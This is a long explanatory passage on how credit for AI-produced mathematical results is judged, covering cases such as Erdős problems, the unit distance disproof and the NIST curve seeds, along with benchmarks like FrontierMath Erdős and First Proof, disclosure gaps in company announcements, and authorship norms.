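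Arb Research's runs are also a fairly good test of changing the user while keeping the model the same. The model still produced proofs without Price, so he wasn't necessary once someone had chosen the problem. The evidence about changing the model is weaker. One Hacker News reader tried Price's prompt on the free version of ChatGPT and didn't get close to a solution. Another tried it with a Pro subscription and got an answer in 20 minutes, but didn't know enough mathematics to tell whether it worked.

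OpenAI publishes only a summary of the model's reasoning, which does not show how the model came up with the idea. In the summary, the model considers random chains early on, drops them, searches for counterexamples and later returns to chains. The function that sets the probabilities in the final chain never appears. Tao wanted to know where the idea first arose and why the model kept it when it abandoned so many others, but he could not find out from the summary or by asking the model follow-up questions.

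### Price and Barreto's other attempts

Price sometimes used more than a single prompt. He wrote on the site's forum that problem 851 had taken more than 20 continuations and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's reasoning time.

He and Barreto had met on a chat server about AI in the summer of 2025, Quanta Magazine reports. In December they began giving batches of Erdős problems to ChatGPT. At first they chose the problems at random and used the free version. An AI researcher then gave each of them a Pro subscription.

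Because GPT-5.2 did badly on problems that the prompt called open, Price and Barreto began what Barreto describes as "gaslighting it into thinking the problem is easier than it actually is". This may work because few passages in the model's training text that begin by calling a problem unsolved go on to solve it. The trick resembles an accomplice signalling to a chess player that a winning move exists. But the accomplice knows that the move exists, whereas Price and Barreto did not know whether their problem was easy, so calling it easy gave the model no information about the mathematics.

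Price's checks in fresh chats may have helped for a similar reason, since a new chat doesn't contain the model's earlier argument that the solution was right. Anyone can copy both methods, and a program can do the second automatically. Neither makes the result certain. Castelvecchi notes that models used this way still miss many errors and report some that don't exist.

This kind of check also doesn't establish whether a solution is new. Barreto and Price believed that their proof for problem 333 made it the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself before any human had. But Erdős had already solved it. When Barreto learned this, he asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully and admitted that he had "fallen for this twice now". The model may have learned Erdős's solution in training or worked out the answer again.

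Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others, went better. By 4 January 2026 the pair had a solution from GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier one. The Decoder gives the same date for the first autonomous solution to an Erdős problem that Tao confirmed. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the start-up Harmonic, to certify that the proof was logically sound. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then had ChatGPT write up the result. People passed the text from one tool to the next and looked for earlier solutions, a role close to that of a harness.

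### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives 12.

With many points, a grid with closer spacing gives more pairs at distance 1. In a large grid with unit spacing, a point well inside the grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 puts those 12 neighbours at distance 1. In 1946 Erdős chose the spacing carefully and got about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that it must do so in any arrangement.

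On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). For infinitely many n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed positive number. This is more pairs than any grid gives when n is large enough. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine outside mathematicians, gives a simplified proof in which δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine, Will Sawin, later raised δ to 0.014.

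The points of an ordinary grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with richer number systems, which form grids in higher dimensions and contain many more differences of length 1. It then projected the points onto the plane. Alon and colleagues say one new ingredient was letting the dimension grow without limit. Most of the other tools already existed.

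Unlike Price, the users in this case worked at OpenAI. Lijie Chen ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified the proof, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, without a harness to search for proof strategies. Sellke and Sawhney then asked outside specialists to check the result. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the number theory involved, says he quickly convinced himself that it was correct.

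Alon and colleagues report that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, an OpenAI tool. But Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that no outside expert had seen the model's original output, only an edited version of its reasoning. The evidence for how little the users did therefore comes from OpenAI, although mathematicians can check the proof for themselves.

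How hard was the problem? Noga Alon of Princeton University writes that many excellent researchers had tried and failed. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thinks that the experts who studied the answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one. Both could easily be right, since most people had been trying to prove the conjecture. Thomas Bloom lists four things a successful mathematician would have needed to do:

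1. spend a lot of time on this problem
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős believed it was true
3. believe that generalising Erdős's grid was worth the effort
4. know enough of a specialised branch of number theory to finish the argument

If one in ten suitable mathematicians met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, only one in 10,000 would meet them all. The problem could then stay open for decades even if every step were within human ability.

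Tim Gowers, another of the nine, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. A hint of k bits saves at most the work of trying all 2ᵏ possible hints, so his rough score is 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time needed to finish the proof after the hint. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Gowers thinks this hint carries more than the one bit it seems to, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. If experts had given that a 5% chance, for example, the hint would carry log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. He suspects that all the hints together would be fairly short, and considerably shorter than those for the human proof of a related conjecture about distinct distances.

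This suggests that the model recombined existing methods more than it invented new ones, though Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. Wood also found very similar ideas in the literature that the model hadn't credited, which she told Scientific American would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew of them.

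Bloom and three other mathematicians have since used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about how sums and products of numbers grow. This suggests that at least some specialists understood the method well enough to reuse it.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about maps made from polynomials. One such map sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y), and another, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how the map stretches space near each point. In this example, it equals 1 everywhere. Keller conjectured that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

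In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a map in three dimensions for which this is false, and said he found it using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The example also settles every higher dimension, because we can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

Unlike the proof of problem 1196, this counterexample needs almost no expert reading. A computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the check is quick but that a blind search would almost certainly have missed the example. Someone who has done the check may still not know why the map works, which is what Tao set out to explain.

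Unlike Price, Alpöge could recognise a promising approach. His statement shows that the model helped, but not how much of the search he directed. He didn't know the answer in advance, as Clever Hans's questioners did, but he could still have steered the model away from bad ideas. So although the counterexample is excellent evidence that the mathematics is right, it is fairly weak evidence about who should get the credit.

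### The elliptic-curve seeds

One such case comes from outside mathematics. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects a large share of internet traffic, and several widely used American standards for it depend on "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explaining where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor, a hidden weakness it could exploit. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, announced a bounty for finding the seeds' origin.

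Three years later, in October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a clock. This makes it much less likely that anyone chose the seeds deliberately, and so that the curves contain a backdoor. Human searchers had been trying joke phrases because an NSA employee remembered that the seeds came from such a phrase.

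Valsorda reproduced the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. This is very strong evidence, because each seed is 160 bits long, and even a billion wrong guesses would have about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of matching a given seed by accident. The search may also have been small once somebody had the right idea. If the clock counted whole seconds, ten years would contain about 315 million starting values, which a computer can try quickly. The difficult part was considering this explanation, with the right generator, instead of the joke.

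Unlike with the proof of problem 1196, there was little left to understand. Anyone who can follow the reproduction knows where the seeds came from.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what found the solution | Who or what checked it | Who understood it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1196 | Price, from Bloom's list | GPT-5.4 Pro | Experts and Lean | Tao, Lichtman and others, over about three weeks |
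| Problem 728 | Price and Barreto, from Bloom's list | GPT-5.2 Pro | Aristotle | Unclear, since ChatGPT wrote the explanation |
| Unit distance | OpenAI staff, who included it in a test | An internal OpenAI model | OpenAI staff, then outside mathematicians | The outside mathematicians, who simplified the proof |
| Jacobian counterexample | Apparently Alpöge | Claude Fable 5, with an unknown amount of help from Alpöge | Anyone with suitable software | Tao and others who analysed the example |
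| Elliptic-curve seeds | Valsorda publicised the question, and Anthropic took it up | An internal Claude model | Valsorda | Anyone who follows the reproduction |

### What a single success can establish

One correct solution is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible. After problem 1196 and the unit distance disproof, it is very hard to maintain that language models can't go beyond their training data, unless "going beyond" means inventing entirely new theory. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that only a year earlier people had thought the models might never be able to do this. Price's case also shows that the user doesn't need to understand the solution.

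A success doesn't show how often models solve such problems, and people hear much less about the failures. Even Arb Research's eight out of ten is the success rate on a problem that everyone already knew the model could solve. Tests that fix their list of problems in advance give a better estimate of the rate on open problems in general.

For the same reason, we can't learn from these cases which prompts work. Price told the model to be creative and got a remarkable proof, but the instruction may have done nothing if most of the people who failed used similar words. We also can't tell whether models are especially good at problems where people had followed a mistaken lead for years, as seems to have happened with problem 1196, the unit distance conjecture and the seeds. Many unsolved problems may have a mistaken lead somewhere in their history, including the ones on which models fail.

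Problem 1196 gives the clearest evidence of how much the user mattered, because other people ran the same model on it without Price and still got proofs. But they ran it on a problem he had already chosen. To learn whether his choice took any skill, we would need to know how many problems he had tried before this one and how often the model solves problems picked at random.

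## How such results are announced, and what the announcements leave out

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that nobody had solved before. In fact it had found existing papers that solved them.

The search began with Mehtaab Sawhney, who later helped verify OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. He had been trying out ChatGPT for searching the mathematical literature, and when he gave it an Erdős problem, it pointed him to a solution. Scientific American reports that he then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

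Sellke's own post carefully described the ten problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then called them "previously unsolved". Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). Weil's post soon disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival company Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing".

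"Open" on Bloom's website meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. He had more than a thousand problems to track, and Erdős alone wrote over 1,000 papers. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that moved from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before the claim about GPT-5. Some of those solutions were already years old, so some of these changes showed only that Bloom had learned of an existing solution. Two months after the GPT-5 claim, Barreto and Price made the same mistake with problem 333.

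The choice between "listed as open" and "previously unsolved" determines who gets credit for the mathematics. If Sellke's wording is right, the credit belongs to the mathematicians who wrote the old papers, and GPT-5 showed only that it could find their work. That is still useful, and Bloom himself called it "impressive enough". Sawhney and Sellke also had to recognise that the papers solved the problems, which Price probably couldn't have done.

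### Four gaps in the evidence

In his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI's mathematical abilities doesn't come from controlled conditions. People announce successes but not failures, often for commercial reasons. They frequently leave out how many attempts they made, how much computing they used, how much humans helped and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Each of these omissions can shift credit from one party to another.

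Unreported failures make a model look more reliable than it is, and they hide the work of the people who sorted its good answers from its bad ones. A project by Google DeepMind shows how large this effect can be, because the company did publish its failures. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a harness around Google's Gemini model in which one part writes a solution, another looks for flaws and a third makes revisions. The team ran it on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, and experts were able to grade 200 of the proposed solutions:

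- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 63 were correct under some reading of the question.
- Only 13 of those 63 answered the question that the graders thought Erdős had meant.

Quanta Magazine reports that nine of the 13 had older solutions, which leaves four. The headline "AI solves four open Erdős problems" would have been true, but it would have left out that four is less than 1% of 700, and that experts had to reject 187 answers to find the 13 good ones.

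Undisclosed costs make it hard to tell who else could get the same result. Anyone can repeat a success that cost $20, but one that cost $200,000 depends on a company's budget, which may have paid for thousands of tries. Feng and colleagues also tested Aletheia on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions weren't public. They give the cost of each answer only as a multiple of the cost of running it on Erdős problem 1051. One answer cost about ten times more than anything they had seen before. Readers can tell the problem was hard for Aletheia, but not whether a university could afford to try it.

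If the human guidance is unclear, we can't tell what the user contributed. After Aletheia solved problem 1051, mathematicians set out to generalize the result. They proved one extension themselves and asked Deep Think, the Gemini reasoning system Aletheia builds on, for another interesting one. Deep Think proposed a theorem without proving it, and the mathematicians then extended and proved it. The team later tried to repeat the work using Deep Think alone, but the original exchange was too messy to reproduce exactly. They report that Deep Think essentially succeeded. Because the human messages in the rerun were different, we can't use it to measure how much the original ones mattered.

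The people involved also have reasons to exaggerate the AI's role. A company gains if its model seems to have worked alone. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians, too, can get more publicity by overstating what AI contributed to their papers.

Finally, the solution may already be in the literature, as it was in October 2025. One of Aletheia's 13 good answers was to problem 397, which Erdős posed in 1980. The team later found that the problem was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Aletheia can search the web, and its model's training data may have included the exam, so this answer is weak evidence that it can solve open problems.

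Researchers have begun to build tests that close some of these gaps. Epoch AI, for example, hopes its benchmark will "add some rigor" to the use of Erdős problems.

### Tao's register of AI contributions

Tao also started a public register of AI contributions to Erdős problems. It separates solutions that an AI produced by itself from those it produced with people, and marks cases where somebody later found an earlier solution. It lists literature searches and translations into Lean separately. The ten results of October 2025 count as literature searches under this system, however old or famous the problems were.

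In the months after October 2025, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, but Scientific American describes most of this help as a souped-up literature search. Someone who saw only the total would badly overestimate how much new mathematics the models had produced.

Tao attached several cautions to the register. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*, he warns that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied. In early 2026 he also noticed that, among the entries, the more an AI had done by itself, the easier or less original the solution tended to be. The solutions that needed no human help were mostly short and used standard techniques. The unit distance disproof in May was a clear exception, so the pattern may already be out of date.

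The register is useful for finding out what kind of help an AI gave, but we can't use it to estimate how often AI succeeds, because it lists contributions and omits most failures.

### Grading autonomy and novelty

Feng and colleagues propose giving each result two grades, one for how much the AI did and one for how much the result matters to mathematics. They compare this to the official levels for self-driving cars, which grade only how much the system does.

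The grade for autonomy is a letter. H means the main mathematical content came from humans and the AI gave minor help. C means humans and the AI both made essential contributions. A means the AI produced the core content without essential human intervention, although people may have posed the question and written the paper. The grade for significance is a number from 0 to 4.

| Level | Meaning | Google DeepMind's own results, February 2026 |
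|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty, suitable for a contest or a student exercise | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040, all A0 |
| 1 | New, but not enough for a professional research paper | Erdős problem 1051, A1 |
| 2 | Publishable in a respectable research journal | A paper calculating certain constants in geometry, A2 |
| 3 | A major advance, fit for one of the top five general journals | None |
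| 4 | A landmark of the kind that comes once in a generation | None |

Luong and Mirrokni (2026), in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think*, confirm that the company claimed no results at level 3 or 4. Level 2 is deliberately very broad and covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, so Feng and colleagues warn against reading A2 as a sign that AI has matched human mathematicians.

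They also suggest publishing a "human–AI interaction card", a short table listing who did what, in order, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. The card for the A2 paper shows a simple exchange in which a person asked about one family of constants, Aletheia answered correctly, and the person asked about two more families in turn.

To see how this works, suppose a retired accountant copies an open question about colouring networks from a public list into a chatbot. The model proves the conjecture for networks with an even number of points but overlooks the odd ones. She can't tell that anything is missing, so she sends the proof to a mathematician. He notices the gap, fills it with an idea of his own and writes a paper, which a research journal accepts. The card would have four lines:

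1. Human: asks the question as it stands on the list.
2. Model: proves the even case.
3. Human: notices that the odd case is missing and proves it.
4. Human: writes the paper.

This is a C2 result, because both sides contributed something essential and the paper was publishable. If the model's only mistake had been a wrong sign, the result would be A2. If somebody found the same proof in a paper from 1985, the result would be removed from the table, as problem 397 was.

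C2 is a fair grade for the theorem, but it's misleading about the accountant's role. It suggests that she and the model worked together, when the essential human contribution came entirely from the mathematician who checked the proof. The scale groups everyone involved together, so it can't distinguish the user from the checker. The grade would also be the same whether she had tried one question or 40.

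The scale doesn't separate the model from the harness either. Feng and colleagues took the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered well and gave them to Deep Think, which used the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computing per problem. It also failed on all three questions behind the A2 paper. The comparison favours Aletheia because the team chose problems Aletheia had already solved, but the results suggest that an A grade can depend heavily on the harness.

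Other scales give quite different impressions of the same work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes six levels, from 0 for an ordinary computational tool to 5 for a system that finds important problems and investigates them without human intervention. A model that proves a theorem someone else chose would get Feng and colleagues' top grade for autonomy, but probably only a 1 on the six-level scale, for performing a single bounded task.

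### The dispute over the Astra results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls them "a selection of ten results", which raises the question of what the company selected them from.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per solution but gave "no news" on how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* gives $2,000 as the total for all ten, so the two accounts differ by up to a factor of ten. If Astra had also spent $2,000 on each of 90 problems it didn't solve, the cost per success, counting failures, would be $20,000.

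The bigger dispute was about credit. OpenAI had written that there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade, but as mathematicians worked through the nearly 250-page paper, some recognised recent ideas in it.

One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented it as its own in its paper. He thinks this "points to research misconduct".

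Another result concerns groups, mathematical objects that describe symmetry, among other things. Mathematicians had long wondered whether simpler groups can approximate every group in a particular way. OpenAI's paper shows that at least one group can't be approximated this way. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he and his colleagues traced the key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. His complaint is milder than Miller's. He says OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the paper, but he blames the company's publicity for making it seem that humans had been stuck.

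OpenAI reworded the statement about a decade without progress. A spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. This doesn't really answer Miller, whose complaint was about credit, not correctness.

A missing citation affects what we can infer about the model from a theorem, though not whether the theorem is true. Readers who don't know about the 2016 paper will think that Astra invented Miller's argument, when it may have learned it in training. The result about groups looks like a recombination of known ideas, and Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The claim about a decade without progress also made the problems look harder than they were. But both earlier papers on groups had been available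 for about seven years, and apparently nobody had combined them.

### Who signs the paper

The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a statement on AI in mathematics that the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and to keep credit and responsibility with humans. Feng and colleagues followed the same principle in their papers, even where an AI's contribution would normally have earned a person co-authorship. They argue that an author must answer for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, which a program like Lean can't check.

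Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends human authorship as a political position, not as something that follows from the meaning of "author".

Authorship conventions vary a lot. The original unit distance paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, credit the Jacobian counterexample to Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, and cite another paper with Claude as its only author. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow suggests on his blog, Computational Complexity, that a released model is just a tool, and that someone who solves a problem with it, even from a single prompt, should disclose its use but needn't add the company as an author.

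Fortnow also imagines a mathematician who writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly passing the messages to ChatGPT and sending back its replies. He thinks the student should be removed as an author, but that it would then feel strange for the mathematician to sign the paper alone. Price's position is similar to the student's, except that he also chose the problem. Tao has a stricter rule of thumb, which is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Price couldn't have published his proof alone under this rule, but he could have with co-authors who understood it.

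Authors are disclosing AI use much more often. Jin and colleagues had a language model search 32,944 mathematics papers from March to August 2026 for such disclosures. The share of papers disclosing any AI use rose from 4.75% in March to 24.14% in the first 20 days of August. The share disclosing a substantive contribution, such as help with a proof, rose from 1.39% to 14.09%. Some of this increase may come from greater openness, especially after the Leiden Declaration. Nobody knows how many authors use AI without disclosing it.

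### What a report has to contain

A sentence disclosing AI use isn't enough to show who or what solved the problem. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) notes that the conventions for documenting this kind of work are still taking shape. Even accounts of the best-known cases omit details, such as how many other problems Price tried and the model's unedited output on the unit distance problem.

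Before readers can attribute a result, they need at least:

- the full prompts, including follow-up messages, to see whether the user supplied any of the mathematics
- the attempt count, including problems that the user or company gave up on
- the cost of the failures as well as the successes, and the harness that the money paid for
- the human edits, preferably with the raw output next to the final version
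- the literature search, with who did it, where they looked and whether the model could search the web
- the method of checking, including whether the checker's objections went back to the model before it found the solution

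## Tests that count every attempt and allow no human help

A well-designed test can supply most of the details on this list. The organisers fix the problems in advance, give each one directly to the AI, and publish every result, including the failures. *AI alone* means a test condition of this kind, in which nobody chooses prompts along the way or edits the answers.

The most direct way to find out whether the user supplied the ability is to remove the user. If the AI solves the same kinds of problem alone, the user's skill wasn't necessary. Success also rules out the Clever Hans explanation, because nobody was there to hint at a method, object to a bad step or pick the best of ten drafts. A failure is harder to interpret, because the AI might have lacked something essential that a user would have supplied, the budget might have been too small, or the software might have crashed.

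In his lecture, Tao turned the claim that AI can do research mathematics into a template: some tools, "at some expense, and with some level of human supervision", can do some tasks at some rate of success. Testing AI alone sets the supervision to zero, and the organisers must fill in the other blanks with numbers.

### Hundreds of open problems at once

Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind in December 2025, using Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems. Of the 200 graded answers, 63 (about 32%) were mathematically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) addressed the actual problem.

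A specialist using the model would probably have prevented many of the other 50 correct answers. When a question's wording allows a trivial answer, someone who knows the subject sees that Erdős can't have meant it and rewords the question. Users who do this contribute to the result, though they may hardly notice.

*Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini*, a January 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, lists five of the 13 solutions as apparently new and eight as already in the literature. Quanta Magazine counts four and nine, probably because of the exam question behind problem 397. Even by the paper's higher count, the rate of new solutions was 5 in 700, or 0.7%.

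In May 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues reduced the trouble with wording by giving a proof-search agent 353 statements that volunteers had already written in Lean. The agent resolved nine of them, or 2.5%, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The nine statements belong to seven problems, because the collection splits some problems into parts and includes easier and harder variants. The agent unambiguously settled four of the seven. For problem 138 it resolved only a variant, and the main question is still open. Lean guaranteed that each proof was valid, but people still had to judge its significance.

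### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski works at Epoch AI. Bloom had criticised the use of his own list as a benchmark because the problems vary so much, so he picked 68 conjectures for *FrontierMath Erdős* from the 652 problems then open. He chose only conjectures whose solution, if a human had produced it, would be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. The models could run programs and search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from before 2023, but had no internet access. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

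This comes close to an ideal substitution test, since the problems, harness and budget stayed the same and only the model changed. Two successes against none could be luck. But Adamczewski and Bloom later reran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures, less systematically and sometimes with a larger budget, and it resolved five of them at least once.

| Erdős problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of the successful attempts |
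|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On problem 74, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all six of its attempts, each for less than $300, while the other four models each tried once and failed. If all ten attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance that the four failures would all belong to the other models would have been 1 in 210. So the newest model almost certainly has an ability that the older ones lack or have much less of. Nobody helped any of the models, so the difference can't come from the users.

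Problem 1, for example, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7}. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". He conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In {3, 5, 6, 7} the largest number is 7/16 of 2⁴, or about 0.44, and the best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as anyone likes, so the conjecture is false.

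The repeated attempts also help show whether the model was reciting something. After a first look, Bloom and Adamczewski think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. As with the reruns of Price's problem, the model seems to have found several ways to solve each problem.

GPT-6 Astra never resolved 63 of the conjectures, most of the list. It completed between two and five attempts on each of 56 of these, and all 172 attempts failed. Three failures on one conjecture are weak evidence that the model's success rate on it is low, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time will fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. But 172 failures across the 56 conjectures mean that the model's success rate can be near 60% on very few of them.

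The Lean requirement probably makes these scores understate mathematical ability. If a model's correct argument relies on a standard theorem missing from Lean's library, the model has to prove that theorem too, which may take more work than the argument itself.

### The price of a solution

At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 2 in 68, each resolution costs $10,200 on average. Adamczewski and Bloom round this to $10,000, a price they say may be modest for an important open problem.

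OpenAI hadn't yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated costs at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. The attempts that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572 each. During the same run the model also disproved Erdős's conjecture in problem 1, but this cost $405, so it isn't counted in the official score. Altogether the run must have cost about $37,000 and produced three resolutions, at roughly $12,000 each.

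Further resolutions cost much more. All the attempts, including the extra ones, cost over $220,000 and resolved five conjectures, or about $44,000 each. The easier conjectures were resolved early and cheaply, and most of the remaining money went on conjectures that are still unresolved.

The $10,200 is an average over the list, not the cost of solving a particular problem. A mathematician who needs an answer to one of the other 63 could spend several times that amount and get nothing. Most people who bring a problem to a model want that particular problem solved. The average is a fair estimate of the cost only for someone who doesn't mind which problem gets solved, such as Price when he went through Bloom's list, or a company looking for an impressive announcement.

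### Larger lists and later models

The 3% figure is for models from late summer 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers with results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. They also rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

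Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, a full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000. That range includes the $10,200 from *FrontierMath Erdős*, although the two lists of problems differ too much for a close comparison.

OpenAI corrected a major fault of its August announcement by publishing the number of attempts. But it published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't confirm that no human supplied any mathematics for the rest. It also chose the list, ran the model and counted the successes itself.

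Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues in Prague (2026) did something similar with public models in *Bolzano*. They had language models extract about 3,800 open problems from research papers, then gave each problem to a harness in which one copy of a model proposes an argument, another copy criticises it and updates a set of notes, and the process repeats for two or four rounds. The models had no web search and couldn't run code, and nobody gave them guidance on individual problems.

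The group estimates, relying partly on the judgement of other language models, that Bolzano solved 214 of the problems, or 5.6%. For the 420 problems from one conference, Zámečník and colleagues counted only solutions that they had checked carefully and that the researchers who wrote the original papers had confirmed. There were four, or about 1%, though for two of them those researchers looked only at the main idea. One of the four solutions is a bowl-shaped function, defined using only fractions, that reaches zero at a single point whose coordinates can't all be written as fractions.

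The true rate for that conference may be higher than 1%, because nobody systematically reviewed the outputs beyond the 41 that the harness flagged as promising. So even when a group publishes the number of attempts, the number of successes it reports depends on how much checking it can do.

### Problems whose solutions only their setters had

When every model fails to solve an open problem, the problem may be very hard, or it may have no solution that anyone could find. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, avoids this ambiguity by using problems that its contributors have solved in their own work but never published. Each problem has a proof of known length that the models can't have seen.

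The project held three rounds in 2026. The February round was an informal experiment. Eleven mathematicians posted ten problems that they had proved in up to five pages each, and released the proofs about a week later. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the mathematicians had tried the problems on public models themselves, and the models produced confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct. A nearly identical proof of one of those two problems turned out to exist already.

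Anyone could submit answers, and some seem to have come from a week of conversation between mathematicians and a model. The rules forbade mathematical help, but nobody could enforce them. Lauren Williams of Harvard University, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that once people take part, it's hard to separate their work from the AI's.

OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. The company first thought six of the model's ten answers were probably correct, then lowered that to five. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked fruitful, asked it to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts.

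Choosing the best of four attempts supplies at most two bits of information, which can't account for a proof. The advice about strategies could have contributed far more, because people were telling the model which of its own ideas to take seriously. But there is no way to tell how much of the difference between OpenAI's five and the organisers' two came from human supervision, because OpenAI also had a newer model, which kept improving during the week. It could solve two of the problems at the start and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training went on.

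### The second round

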